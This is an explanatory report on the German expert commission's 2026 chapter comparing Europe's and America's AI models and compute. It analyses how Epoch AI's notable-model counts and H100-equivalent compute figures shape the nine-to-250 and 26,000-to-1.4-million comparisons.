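# The 2026 German Expert Commission Report on Europe's Gap to the United States in AI Models and Compute

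## What did the German commission report in February 2026?

The Commission of Experts for Research and Innovation (Expertenkommission Forschung und Innovation, EFI) is an independent panel of six professors that advises Germany's federal government on research and innovation policy. On February 11, 2026, the panel gave Chancellor Friedrich Merz its annual report, which includes a chapter comparing artificial intelligence (AI) in Germany and the European Union with AI in the United States and China. According to the chapter, the gaps are widest in AI models and computing capacity. Germany produced nine notable AI models between 2023 and 2025, while the United States produced 250. In 2025, the publicly documented capacity of large data centers was equivalent to about 26,000 Nvidia H100 chips in Germany and roughly 1.4 million in the United States.

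### The commission and its mandate

The commission analyzes the strengths and weaknesses of the German innovation system, compared with other countries and over time, and uses that analysis to make proposals. It has advised the government since 2008, according to the press release for the new report, EFI's *Künstliche Intelligenz muss in die Anwendung kommen* (2026) ("AI must reach practical use"). However, EFI dates its establishment to a 2011 government decision on its website.

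Irene Bertschek, who heads research on the digital economy at the ZEW institute in Mannheim, chairs the panel, and Carolin Häussler of the University of Passau is her deputy. The other members are Guido Bünstorf (Kassel), Joachim Henkel (Technical University of Munich), Christoph M. Schmidt (the RWI institute and Bochum) and Friederike Welter (the IfM institute in Bonn and Siegen). Judging by the posts listed in the English summary of EFI's *Report on Research, Innovation and Technological Performance in Germany* (2026), all six work in economics or management and none in computer science. They thank more than a hundred outside experts, but the AI chapter is still innovation economics. It compares publications, patents, models, firms and spending, and does not test how well any model performs. Much of the data on publications and patents comes from *Wege zur Stärkung der Forschung und Anwendung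 von künstlicher Intelligenz in Europa* by Weber, Dachs and colleagues (2026), a study the commission ordered.

The commission's recommendations are not binding, but its reports follow a fixed route through the institutions. The research ministry sent the 2026 report to the Bundestag, the federal parliament, on February 26 under a 2006 parliamentary resolution. The Bundestag issued it on March 2 as EFI's *Gutachten zu Forschung, Innovation und technologischer Leistungsfähigkeit Deutschlands 2026* (2026). The Bundestag's (2026) agenda for the research committee's March 4 meeting includes a discussion with the commission. The government also replies in writing, but slowly. The Bundesregierung (2026), or federal government, published its reply to the 2025 report on February 12, 2026, one day after it received the 2026 report.

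AI is one of seven topics in the report. Part A deals with current policy: the High-Tech Agenda Germany (the government's July 2025 program for six key technologies), security-related research, European research policy, and the "28th regime," a proposed EU-wide legal form for companies that would exist beside the 27 national ones. Part B has three core topics: innovation in the Mittelstand (Germany's owner-managed firms), competition in higher education, and AI. The AI chapter, B 3, is EFI's *Entwicklung und Anwendung von künstlicher Intelligenz in Deutschland und Europa* (2026). Only the German text is authoritative.

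### Models, chips and compute

An AI model is a computer program whose behavior depends on numerical values called parameters. During training, a learning algorithm sets those values using large amounts of data. Inference is the use of the trained model to compute an output from a user's input, such as a question or an image. Developers train foundation models, such as the language models behind chatbots, on broad, general data so that they or others can build specific applications on them. A specialized model, such as one that interprets medical scans, learns from data in a single field.

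The number of parameters affects what a model can do. Teuken-7B, from the publicly funded German research project OpenGPT-X, has 7 billion parameters, while the leading commercial models have more than 500 billion, according to EFI.

Training and inference both consist of vast numbers of simple calculations, many of which can run at the same time. Graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first developed for computer graphics, are good at this. The American company Nvidia has an estimated share of more than 80 percent of the GPU market. "Compute" means the capacity of such chips available to a company or country. Training a large model can occupy thousands of GPUs for weeks or months. A single act of inference needs very little compute by comparison, but the provider of a mass-market product has to answer requests around the clock. A shortage of compute therefore limits both which models a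 country can train and how widely it can run any model at home, including models from abroad.

Data centers contain several generations of chips, so analysts count them in a common unit, the H100-equivalent. The H100 is an Nvidia GPU that has been on the market since 2022, and a chip with twice its performance counts as two H100-equivalents.

### Findings

The commission concludes from its comparison that Germany and the EU are capable in research, middling in patented inventions and comparatively poor at developing innovative products. It calls this a familiar picture.

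The EU published more AI research in 2024 than the United States, and only China published more than the EU. Germany, with 14,415 publications, ranked fifth among countries and first within the EU. For patents, the commission looks at "transnational" applications, which inventors file through the international patent system or at the European Patent Office. The United States and China dominate these applications. Germany filed 1,709 from 2020 to 2022, well behind Japan and South Korea but more than any other EU country.

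Germany and the EU do worst in models. The commission took its data from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group that classes a model as notable if it meets at least one criterion for citations, training cost, users or state-of-the-art performance. The EU released 24 notable models from 2023 to 2025, including eleven from France and nine from Germany. Research institutions produced most of the German models, often with American partners (TU Berlin worked with Google, for example) but never with organizations from other EU states. The German companies on the list are DeepL, deepset and Bosch.

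The commission's compute figures also come from Epoch AI. The commission puts Germany at "around 26,000 publicly recorded" H100-equivalents and says this is orders of magnitude below the American level. According to a note under the chart, the data cover only 10 to 20 percent of the world's large data centers, and readers should treat the figures as relative, not exact. The commission also says that public bodies operate most of Germany's AI compute, and that EU state aid law lets private companies use this public compute only for pre-competitive work.

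The commission's text gives the figures of nine models and 26,000 H100-equivalents, but the American totals appear only as bars in its charts. The only comparison of American compute in the text is that the United States has about six times China's capacity. The figures of 250 models and roughly 1.4 million H100-equivalents come from a news article, The Decoder's *Germany and Europe's AI sector has strong research but few models* (2026), which attributes both to the Epoch AI data that the commission used. The 1.4 million is therefore a journalist's figure for a bar in the commission's chart, and anyone citing it should keep the "roughly."

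| Measure | Germany | EU | United States | Where the US figure is in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable AI models, 2023–2025 | 9 | 24 | 250 | The Decoder |
| Publicly documented compute in large data centers, 2025 (H100-equivalents) | about 26,000 | bar in chart only | roughly 1.4 million | The Decoder |
| AI-related spending, 2023 | €22.1 billion | about €130 billion | €310 billion | EFI |
| The same as a share of GDP | 0.53% | 0.75% | 1.22% | EFI |
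| Venture capital that investors put into AI, 2025 | no figure | $13.1 billion | $119.8 billion | EFI |
| AI companies, February 2025 | 1,980 | 9,709 | 21,719 | EFI |

The gap in investment is much smaller than the gap in models or compute, at least for 2023. The spending figures are OECD estimates that include research and development, data, and equipment. Research and development made up 49 percent of the German total and 29 percent of the American one. The commission believes that the gap widened in 2025, when American investment rose steeply and European investment more slowly. For venture capital, where it has 2025 data, the gap is far larger, at about nine to one.

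Finally, EFI writes that many experts consider the lack of available data the greatest obstacle to AI in Europe, ahead of the lack of compute. American developers typically train on public internet data and seem to accept the risk of lawsuits. In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law on personal data, further restricts the use of such data, and developers are unsure how courts and authorities will interpret it. The commission reports that legal doubts delayed some foundation models from German research by several months, and that the researchers eventually released them under a license that excludes commercial use. It does not name the models. The commission considers it almost absurd that American providers sell models in Europe whose training did not follow GDPR rules.

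The one plainly favorable trend is the growing use of AI by German firms. According to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, the share of firms with at least ten employees that use AI rose from 11.6 percent in 2023 to 26.0 percent in 2025, which put Germany eighth in the European comparison. The commission cautions that such surveys do not distinguish a simple chat tool from an AI agent that carries out business processes.

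Based on these findings, the commission recommends that the EU provide 10 to 15 percent of the world's compute within five years, mainly through private investment. Germany would need faster permits and larger power grids to attract that investment. The EU's planned AI gigafactories, partly public facilities of about 100,000 H100-equivalents each, should open in stages, on sites that make economic sense, and should not depend on subsidies permanently. The government should press for changes to the GDPR that make it easier to train foundation models. For generative AI, the commission suggests a "misuse principle," under which developers could use data as long as they did not abuse it. It also wants public money for a private European partnership to build an open-source foundation model, with the EU and its member states as permanent "anchor customers," because such a model stays competitive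 only if someone keeps paying for new versions. Germany should work with Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea toward a third AI hub alongside the United States and China. Research funds should go to energy-efficient models and to approaches that might bring the next fundamental breakthrough. For start-ups, the commission asks for the 28th regime, better conditions for venture capital, a fix to the taxation of employee shares and more public contracts.

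### The warning of 2024

The commission had said much the same two years earlier. On February 28, 2024, under its previous chair Uwe Cantner, it gave Chancellor Olaf Scholz a report in which it said that the race to catch up in AI had to begin. In the press release, Stifterverband's *Schlüsseltechnologie künstliche Intelligenz* (2024), Häussler said that China and the United States dominated AI development while Germany and the EU were falling behind, and that neither was a leader in large language models. Bertschek said that Germany lacked the compute to train and use AI models. A survey for the report found that 10 percent of manufacturers and 30 percent of information-sector firms used AI in 2023, but only 6 and 15 percent, respectively, considered themselves highly competitive in it.

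The commission's diagnosis has barely changed since 2024, but its remedies are bolder. The 2024 release asked for basic research, high-performance computers, a competitive data infrastructure and AI skills in schools, universities and vocational training. It did not ask for a numerical share of world compute, a change to the GDPR or a permanent role for the state as customer. The Decoder traces the finding back to the commission's 2022 report, which had already attributed Germany's weakness in AI to application rather than research. Either the advice has had little effect, or too few years have passed for any effect to appear in counts of models and chips.

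### Reception

The governing parties took the report as an endorsement. On the day of the handover, the parliamentary group of the Social Democrats (SPD), the junior coalition partner, published a statement, SPD-Fraktion's *EFI-Gutachten 2026* (2026), and used its headline to declare that the government's course on innovation had been confirmed. Holger Mann, the group's rapporteur, also read the report as a clear instruction to turn more research into business. He was less enthusiastic about two of the AI proposals, saying that the open-source foundation model and the state as anchor customer "should be debated," and he did not mention the GDPR.

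The government gave its fullest response around the middle of the year in its research report, the *Bundesbericht Forschung und Innovation*, which was on the research committee's agenda for June 24 (Bundestag, *Tagesordnung*, 2026). In the report, the Bundesregierung (2026) acknowledges the commission's finding that Germany needs to catch up and is comparatively weak in AI and microelectronics. It presents the High-Tech Agenda as in line with the commission's recommendations and cites the commission in support of open-source models, higher investment and more computing infrastructure. It also sets the government's own goal of AI generating 10 percent of economic output by 2030. The report's section on AI as a key technology includes neither the compute target nor the proposal to amend the GDPR.

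Justus Liebig University Giessen's *EFI Report 2026 to the German Chancellor* (2026) quotes Bertschek as saying that the coalition had "already taken decisive initial measures," among them the High-Tech Agenda and a new ministry for digital affairs. But in the AI chapter, EFI points out that Germany budgeted about €5 billion for its national AI strategy from 2018 to 2025 and had used only €2.8 billion for specific projects by the end of 2024. It found no reliable evaluation of whether the spending had been effective. EFI also says that central structural reforms of the state are still outstanding and that the design of the planned digital platform for public administration is unclear.

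The German government and the commission differ in emphasis on gigafactories. The government is preparing to bring at least one to Germany. The commission does not oppose a German site, but it wants the location chosen on economic criteria, warns against politically motivated choices, and counts Germany's high electricity prices among the country's disadvantages.

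## What does the count of nine models against 250 measure?

The commission counted only models that Epoch AI classes as notable. In the endnotes to its report, EFI (2026) lists Epoch's four tests, of which a model has to pass only one:

- more than 5,000 citations;
- training costs above $1 million, or at least 1 percent of the cost of the most expensive model trained so far, whichever is higher;
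- more than one million active users a month;
- state-of-the-art performance.

Only the last test measures how well a model works. Citations reflect its influence on other researchers, user numbers reflect its commercial reach, and training cost reflects what the developer spent, whether or not the model turned out well.

The cost test gets harder to pass as the most expensive models become more expensive. If the record cost were $500 million, for example, a developer would have to spend $5 million to pass, and a $2 million model that once qualified on cost would no longer qualify.

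Small teams have a better chance with the performance test. Under the criteria in Epoch AI's documentation, *Inclusion*, a model passes if it was probably the best at the time for "a task of genuine interest." The usual evidence is a top result on a recognized benchmark, a standard test for comparing models. Epoch recognizes a benchmark if it has at least 100 citations, if three or more research groups have made at least ten submissions to it, or if it appeared in a reputable peer-reviewed venue. The task can be narrow. Epoch accepted GraphCast, a weather prediction model, because its developers had compared it with other weather models on a shared database. A university group can therefore produce a notable model without a large budget by setting a record on an established task. Most of the German research models probably qualified this way.

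### Changes in the definition

Epoch's current criteria are broader than the commission's summary of them. According to Epoch's documentation, a model can also qualify if it is historically significant or if Epoch's staff decide it is as notable as the others on the list. For example, the staff might include a model that is unusually cheap for its performance, even if it holds no record.

The thresholds have also changed. Epoch AI's older *Epoch Database Guide* required only 1,000 citations and had no cost test. Its overview page, *AI Models*, still gives the 1,000 figure but also mentions the $1 million cost test. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records neither change, so users of the data cannot tell from it when the definition changed. The commission, which consulted the documentation in January 2026, used the stricter threshold of 5,000 citations.

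For models released between 2023 and 2025, the citation test probably matters little under either threshold, because few papers collect thousands of citations within two or three years. EFI says in an endnote on publications that most recent AI papers have hardly had time to be cited. Models therefore qualify for the list mainly through performance, cost or users, and a developer needs money to meet the cost criterion and a mass market to meet the user criterion. The commission describes the number of models as a market-oriented indicator of a country's innovative strength. But to some extent the count measures the same shortage of capital and compute that the commission documents elsewhere, so the gap in models is not independent evidence of German weakness.

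### The results by country

None of the nine German models had a partner elsewhere in the EU, so they do not overlap with France's eleven, and the other 25 member states account for only four of the EU's 24. The American figure of 250 comes from The Decoder and is consistent with the commission's chart, whose axis runs to 300. The chart shows China and the United Kingdom as bars without numbers. In the text, the commission says only that China is clearly behind the United States but well ahead of the United Kingdom and the EU.

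Research institutions produced most of the German models, which is unusual. Worldwide, companies produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 and universities produced one, according to *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the AI Index, an annual data report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). The chapter also uses Epoch's data.

In absolute numbers, the United States leads Germany by about 28 to 1 and the EU by about 10 to 1, but it is also much larger than Germany. The table below therefore adjusts the counts for population and gross domestic product (GDP). The populations are rounded to 340 million for the United States, 84 million for Germany and 450 million for the EU. The GDP figures are derived from the commission's data on AI spending in 2023. For example, American spending of €310 billion was 1.22 percent of GDP, which implies a GDP of about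 €25.4 trillion. The same calculation gives €4.2 trillion for Germany and €17.3 trillion for the EU, which is consistent with EFI's statement that Germany accounted for 24 percent of the EU's GDP that year.

| | Notable models, 2023–2025 | Per million inhabitants | Per €1 trillion of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 250 | 0.74 | 9.8 |
| Germany | 9 | 0.11 | 2.2 |
| EU | 24 | 0.05 | 1.4 |
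| Ratio, United States to Germany | 28 to 1 | 7 to 1 | 4.6 to 1 |
| Ratio, United States to EU | 10 to 1 | 14 to 1 | 7 to 1 |

Most of the gap between Germany and the United States in the headline figures is therefore due to the countries' difference in size, but the remaining gap is still large. Germany would have produced about 41 notable models in three years, instead of nine, if it had matched the American rate per euro of GDP, and about 62 if it had matched the American rate per inhabitant.

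Dividing by population instead widens the EU's gap to the United States, because the EU has more inhabitants. Within the EU, Germany produced more notable models than its share of GDP would suggest, with 38 percent of the models and 24 percent of the GDP.

Neither divisor gives a natural target for the number of models. A large model is expensive to develop, but its developer can sell it worldwide, so one would expect a few places to produce most of them, as with airliners or operating systems. A country with a sixth of America's GDP does not need a sixth as many models. The EU's economy is about two-thirds the size of America's, so size is a much weaker justification for its producing so few.

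### Is the American figure right?

The figure of 250 is difficult to reconcile with the AI Index. Its charts show 119 notable models from all countries in 2023, 98 in 2024 and 95 in 2025, or 312 in total. The index attributes 50 of the 2025 models to the United States. The US total could reach 250 only if American developers had been involved in 200 of the 217 models from 2023 and 2024.

That is very unlikely. The index counts 30 Chinese models in 2025 and reports that numbers fell in all major regions that year, so China must have had more than 30 in 2024. This leaves fewer than 68 for the United States in 2024, apart from any joint US-Chinese models. Even if every notable model of 2023 had been American, the three-year American total would be at most about 236. The index notes that its yearly totals may not match other counts exactly, because Epoch has not categorized every model by type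 of access.

Earlier editions of the index gave still lower numbers. According to a summary from Fudan University, they listed 61 US models for 2023 and 40 for 2024, and 15 Chinese models for each year. Adding the 2025 figures of 50 and 30 brings the totals to 151 for the United States and 60 for China. Both totals are probably too low, because Epoch keeps adding older models to its database after each edition appears.

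Timing does not explain the difference either. The commission consulted the data on January 16, 2026, and the AI Index used a copy from February 12. The most likely explanation is that the commission selected models from Epoch's database more broadly than Stanford did. Its endnote on sources cites both the database and the 2025 edition of the AI Index but does not describe the selection. If the commission applied the same broad selection to every country, the ratio of 28 to 1 is valid for that selection. But the 250 can't be reliably combined with yearly figures from the AI Index, for example to calculate a trend.

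Such a trend is easy to get wrong because the index's figures change between editions. The Next Web (2026) compared the new edition with the old one and reported that the American count had grown modestly in 2025 and the Chinese count had doubled from 15 to 30. Within the new edition, where Epoch's later additions raise the figures for 2024, both countries' counts fell. The figures for 2025 also differ between versions of the chapter, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026). The PDF gives 50 American and 30 Chinese models, while the web page gives 59 and 35.

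The AI Index's figures for Europe are worse than the commission's. The index counts two notable European models in 2025, one French and one British. Germany had none, and the EU had one, compared with 50 for the United States. Some 2025 models may be missing because the index used data from only six weeks after the end of the year. But if the figures hold, nearly all of the commission's 24 EU models date from 2023 and 2024, and the EU's output then fell steeply, which the commission's three-year total doesn't show.

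Epoch's database has grown since then. It contained 3,545 models of all kinds on June 13, 2026, and Epoch AI's *Records*, the part of the documentation that describes the data fields, gives a total of 3,731. Of these, 1,128 met at least one test of notability. A count by country from today's data would differ from the commission's. The German count is so small that two more models would lower the ratio of American to German models from about 28:1 to 23:1.

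### Distortions in the count

The count treats a university's record-breaking system for a narrow task the same as a general-purpose model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars and has hundreds of millions of users. It therefore understates the gap in economic and technical weight, because most of the German models come from research institutions, while the American total includes the products of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

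Joint work has a similar effect. Epoch's database can list several countries for one model, based on the organizations that developed it. The AI Index assigns a model to every country in which at least one author's institution is based, and acknowledges that this leads to double counting. A model by TU Berlin and Google counts in full for both Germany and the United States. It is one of nine German models but one of 250 American ones. If four of the nine German models had American partners and each country received half a point per joint model, Germany would have seven models and the United States 248, a ratio of 35 to 1. Without the joint models, Germany would have five. The true number of joint models may be higher or lower, but counting them in full overstates the relative output of the country that depends more on partners.

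The data also exaggerate the gap because Epoch AI can count only models that it finds and that developers document. Its staff follow the news, benchmarks and releases from the best-known laboratories, and it runs a weekly automated search for new models. It aims to add prominent models within days, but less prominent ones can take months. Coverage is best for language and vision models and probably worse in specialized fields such as audio. If a German manufacturer trains a model for its own machines and publishes neither a paper nor a benchmark result, the model is very unlikely to appear on the list. In a separate analysis of the data, Epoch also notes that models trained with less compute are less likely to meet its criteria or to have public documentation. The number of German models missing for these reasons is unknown.

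Epoch's way of counting model families probably also favors the United States. When a developer releases several versions of a model, Epoch prefers to list the one that used the most compute, but it includes others if they are notable themselves. A company that releases new versions every few weeks can thus collect many entries. The AI Index attributes 19 notable models to OpenAI in 2025 alone, more than twice the number the commission found for all of Germany in three years. Those entries all come from one very productive company, so the gap in the number of organizations able to build notable models is smaller than 28 to 1.

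Finally, a country's total depends on where companies are based. In its ranking of organizations, the AI Index counts research by DeepMind, a laboratory in London, under its American owner, Google. Epoch also has a "multinational" label for organizations associated with more than one country. When a foreign company employs researchers in Germany, their work may therefore not appear in the German total, which would make Germany look weaker as a place for research. But assigning models by owner is a reasonable way to measure who controls them.

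These distortions do not fully cancel out, and the available data are not enough to calculate a corrected ratio. The commission's count probably overstates the gap in how many publicly documented models Germany contributes, but it probably understates the gap in how much advanced AI German organizations produce on their own.

### Other ways to compare countries

Europe is much closer to the United States when models do not have to pass the notability tests. A chart in *The AI Weekly* (2026), published by the Japanese bank MUFG, uses data from the AI Index and Epoch to count AI models of all kinds. It shows 1,618 for the United States, 849 for China and 666 for Europe and Central Asia, an American lead over Europe of only 2.4 to 1. The figures are cumulative, since the totals for all regions add up to 3,685, about the size of Epoch's entire database. They cover a longer period than the commission's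 three years, and the region is larger than the EU and includes the United Kingdom. The comparison therefore cannot show how much of the difference from the commission's count is due to the notability tests. It does suggest that Europe's deficit is much greater among the models that attract attention, money and users than among documented models in general.

Training compute is a stricter measure. Researchers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer performs during training. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2017* (2025) uses Epoch's data to count only systems trained with more than 10²³ FLOP. It assigns each system to the location of its primary organization, which reduces the problem of joint papers.

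As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of a word. Epoch uses this rule to estimate that Meta's Llama 2, an American model with 70 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens, took 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP to train, more than eight times the threshold. A model with 7 billion parameters, the size of Germany's Teuken-7B, would need about 2.4 trillion tokens to reach the threshold of 10²³ FLOP. Grok-3, which the American company xAI released in February 2025, was the first model in Epoch's dataset with an estimated training compute above 10²⁶ FLOP. Two notable models would count equally in the commission's total even if one had used a thousand times as much compute as the other.

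Epoch expected about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, if trends continued. Germany's share of these would be a better measure of its position at the frontier than its share of all notable models. But compute is an imperfect measure too. Epoch has figures for only 38 percent of the models in its database, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish many of the details needed to calculate them. Even an estimate that Epoch labels "confident" may be wrong by a factor of three, and a "speculative" one by a factor of thirty. And because compute is an input, a developer that achieves the same result with less of it scores worse.

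Performance rankings compare what models can do, so a country can have far fewer models than another and still rank close behind it if its best model is good enough. In 2024 the United States had 40 notable models and China had 15, according to the edition of the AI Index published at the time. Yet Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) reports that a Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1, briefly matched the best American model in February 2025. In March 2026 the top American model, from Anthropic, led by only 2.7 percent.

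Germany and the EU could in principle do the same, since one excellent model would matter more than a dozen modest ones. But the AI Index shows little sign of this in 2025. None of the twenty organizations it ranks by number of notable models that year is based in the EU. The list includes Chinese, American and South Korean developers, and ranges from OpenAI with 19 models to several with one.

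## What does the compute figure of 26,000 against 1.4 million measure?

The commission's compute figures estimate the combined theoretical speed, in H100-equivalents, of the large computer clusters that researchers found in public sources. The estimate is about 26,000 for Germany and roughly 1.4 million for the United States, a ratio of 54 to 1, which is almost twice the ratio for notable models. Relative to the size of the two economies, the ratio is about 9 to 1, and per inhabitant it is about 13 to 1.

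### The unit

To convert a cluster into H100-equivalents, one multiplies the number of chips of each type by that type's performance relative to an H100, and adds up the results:

H100-equivalents = sum over all chip types of (number of chips × performance of one chip ÷ performance of one H100)

Chips calculate faster at lower numerical precision, meaning with fewer bits for each number. To convert chips to H100 equivalents, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the commission's compute data, takes each chip's performance at the lowest precision it supports (32, 16 or 8 bits) and divides it by the performance of an H100 at 8 bits. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, according to *KI-Rechenzentren in Deutschland* ("AI data centers in Germany"), a report by Fox, Privitera and Schnitzer (2025) from the AI policy organization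 KIRA.

Italy's supercomputer Leonardo, for example, has 13,824 Nvidia A100s, the generation before the H100. An A100 performs 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, 0.315 times as many as an H100. Leonardo therefore has about 4,360 H100-equivalents, close to the roughly 4,300 given in the endnotes to EFI's *Gutachten 2026* (2026).

The capacity of a cluster with several types of chip is the sum of the H100-equivalents of each type. In June 2025, Elon Musk said that Colossus, his company xAI's cluster in Memphis, had 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 GB200s. An H100 or H200 counts as one H100-equivalent and a GB200 as about 2.5, so Fox and colleagues put Colossus at about 275,000, more than ten times Germany's recorded capacity.

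The rule compares every chip with the H100's 8-bit performance, which is twice its 16-bit performance. This puts chips at a disadvantage if they have no 8-bit mode or are no faster at 8 bits than at 16. Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, has 37,632 AMD chips that are equally fast at 8 and 16 bits. Epoch AI lists it at 7,283 H100-equivalents in its documentation of the data fields. Comparing both chips at 16 bits would give about 14,600.

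The choice of precision affects some country comparisons more than others. In the data for March 2025, the United States had 7.7 times as much compute as China in H100-equivalents but only 4.8 times as much in 16-bit operations, probably because many Chinese entries have no 8-bit figure. The United States had 17 times as much compute as the EU in H100-equivalents and 16 times as much in 16-bit operations. Precision therefore explains very little of the gap between Germany and the United States.

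The unit also leaves out several things that determine how useful a cluster is:

- **Memory.** The H200 has more and faster memory than the H100 but counts the same. The H20, a chip that Nvidia designed for sale in China, has about a seventh of the H100's computing performance. According to Pilz and colleagues, it nevertheless matches the H100 in some inference tasks because it can read data from memory quickly.
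- **Networking.** The chips in a cluster constantly exchange data during training, and slow connections leave them waiting. An operator can usually fix this for 10 to 20 percent of the cluster's cost.
- **Software.** On paper, AMD's MI300X is faster than the H100. The research firm SemiAnalysis still found it less useful for large-scale training, because Nvidia's software is more mature.
- **Utilization.** The figures assume that every chip works at its theoretical maximum. Fox and colleagues assume that developers achieve about 40 percent of this in training and 15 percent in inference.

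Epoch AI says the H100-equivalent "isn't a well defined measurement" and gives only a rough sense of a cluster's size. The measure works fairly well for clusters built since about 2021, which account for nearly all of the recorded German capacity.

### The dataset

Pilz and colleagues, who work at Georgetown University, Epoch AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, compiled the data because no public list of AI clusters existed. The best-known ranking of supercomputers, the Top500, relies on voluntary entries, and cloud companies have little reason to take part, since the test occupies machines they could otherwise rent out. The Top500 also measures calculations at 64-bit precision, which AI hardly uses.

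The researchers ran automated Google searches for terms such as "AI supercomputer" and "H100 cluster," covering January 2019 to March 2025 in 12-day windows. They also searched country by country for each year. They used GPT-4o, a language model, to extract the names of clusters and the numbers of chips from the more than 20,000 resulting web pages. After removing duplicates, they had about 2,500 possible clusters, which they checked by hand. They added systems from the Top500, Epoch's database of AI models and other lists, and two analysts searched Chinese-language sources.

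This gave them 825 entries, of which they used 470 for their analysis. They left out planned systems, likely duplicates, doubtful reports, and systems that, when they opened, had less than 1 percent of the performance of the world's leading system. They also left out clusters spread over several sites; Epoch AI's inclusion criteria require a cluster's chips to be on a single campus.

The search probably worked less well for Germany than for the United States. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed clusters announced in languages other than English or Chinese. Big projects like JUPITER make international news, but a medium-sized German company that buys a few hundred GPUs might mention the purchase only in a German press release, if at all.

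To find out how much they had missed, the researchers compared their data with four outside benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Share covered by the dataset |
|---|---|
| AI chips that manufacturers produced up to 2025 | 9 to 13% |
| AI chips owned by eight large companies, end of 2024 | 14 to 16% |
| Total computing performance in China, 2020 to 2024 | 10 to 20% |
| Clusters used for the 25 largest known training runs | about half |

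They concluded from these comparisons that the dataset covers 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity. The benchmarks are uncertain because they rely partly on press reports and analysts' guesses about sales.

Coverage varies widely around this average. The dataset includes 43 percent of Meta's H100s but about 5 percent of Google's and none of Apple's. It covers at least a fifth, and possibly a third or more, of all H100s and H200s, but less than 4 percent of TPUs, Google's own AI chips. Nvidia's customers often publicize their purchases, and Nvidia encourages it. Google has mostly used TPUs in its own data centers and seldom says how many it has installed.

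The commission used a later version of the data, consulted in January 2026. In the March 2025 version, the United States had 850,000 H100-equivalents, China 110,000 and the EU 50,000. The American total of roughly 1.4 million is about 65 percent higher after less than a year, though some of the increase may come from existing clusters that Epoch had not yet recorded.

Epoch AI has since renamed the dataset and now describes it as deprecated. The *GPU Clusters* page refers readers to Epoch's newer database of frontier data centers, which also uses satellite images. The commission will have difficulty updating the comparison in its next report unless it changes its source.

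### What the German total consists of

The commission does not list the machines behind its figure of 26,000, but the KIRA report names the most important ones. The report's table draws on Epoch's data and the authors' own research.

| System | Location | Opened | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER | Jülich | 2025 | 23,762 Nvidia GH200 | 23,762 |
| JUWELS Booster | Jülich | 2020 | 3,744 Nvidia A100 | 1,181 |
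| Hunter | Stuttgart | 2025 | 752 AMD MI300A | 745 |
| Capella | Dresden | 2024 | 624 Nvidia H100 | 624 |
| hessian.AI fortythree | Darmstadt | 2024 | 912 Nvidia A100 and H100 | 479 |
| Helma | Nuremberg | 2024 | 384 Nvidia H100 | 384 |
| Total | | | | 27,175 |

JUPITER accounts for about 92 percent of the commission's German total. Without it, Germany would have little more than 2,000 recorded H100-equivalents, and the American total would be over 600 times as large. Adding one private data center with 20,000 H100-equivalents, the size EFI estimates for a project announced by Deutsche Telekom, would lower the ratio from 54 to 1 to about 30 to 1. Because a single facility can change the ratio this much, it is a poor measure of progress from year to year.

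The six machines together have slightly more capacity than the commission's total, probably because some of them are too small for Epoch's dataset. The dataset's minimum size depends on the world's largest cluster. It was below 1,000 H100-equivalents until August 2024 and had risen to 2,000 by March 2025. Hunter, which opened in 2025 with 745 H100-equivalents, would have been well below the minimum, as would a cluster of 1,000 H100s installed by a German company at that time. The United States has small clusters too, but they make up a smaller share of its total, which includes several clusters of 50,000 H100-equivalents or more.

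All six German machines serve public research. Worldwide, companies owned about 80 percent of the recorded capacity in 2025, according to Pilz and colleagues. German companies and cloud providers certainly have AI chips too, but almost none of them appear in the data. The figure of 26,000 therefore shows only that the researchers could not identify a large private cluster in Germany.

Many research machines also do other work. Epoch AI notes that many GPU clusters run tasks unrelated to AI, and scientists use JUPITER for simulations as well as for training models. The American total also includes government research machines such as El Capitan in California, but El Capitan's roughly 44,000 H100-equivalents are only 3 percent of that total. In this respect, the comparison probably understates the American lead over Germany in AI compute.

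The data also classify clusters by location rather than by user. GPUs that a German company rents in Virginia count as American capacity, and an American provider's data center in Frankfurt would count as German. The ratio therefore does not measure how much compute German companies can obtain. It better indicates how much they could still use if foreign providers or governments cut off access, although even a cluster in Germany might have a foreign operator.

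JUPITER is more useful for training than the small German total might suggest, because its chips are all in one place. At 16-bit precision and 40 percent utilization, the whole machine could do the training calculations for Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 in about one day. A model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, a threshold Grok-3 crossed in early 2025, would take about four months. Colossus could do the same work in less than two weeks. No single project could occupy JUPITER for four months without displacing other researchers.

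### Why the missing capacity matters

Beyond the warning under its chart, the commission says in its endnotes that the data cannot show a country's total AI compute. It adds that the dataset tends to cover public and scientific machines more fully than private ones, which can favor countries with many public supercomputers. It also says that TPUs are badly underrepresented, that differences in transparency can distort comparisons between countries, and that the Chinese figure is probably too low because China publishes hardly any data.

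Despite this, the commission considers the data robust for relative orders of magnitude. This is reasonable for the basic finding that the United States is far ahead. But the distortions in the endnotes affect relative figures too. If the researchers had missed the same share of capacity everywhere, the ratio between two countries would be correct. If they missed different shares, it has to be corrected:

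True ratio = 54 × German coverage ÷ American coverage

Nobody knows how much of Germany's compute the data covers. Pilz and colleagues call their country data robust because they could check it against other sources, but they found a usable total only for China.

For the same reason, dividing 26,000 by the coverage rate does not give a reliable total for Germany. The result would be between 130,000 and 260,000 H100-equivalents. Pilz and colleagues suggest something similar in a chart note, which says that each country's true capacity is probably five to ten times higher. But the coverage rate of 10 to 20 percent is a world average that depends heavily on what large American and Chinese companies disclose. JUPITER is fully recorded, and its existence is not evidence that Germany has another four to nine unrecorded machines of the same size. Germany's missing capacity could be far smaller than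 the calculation implies, or larger.

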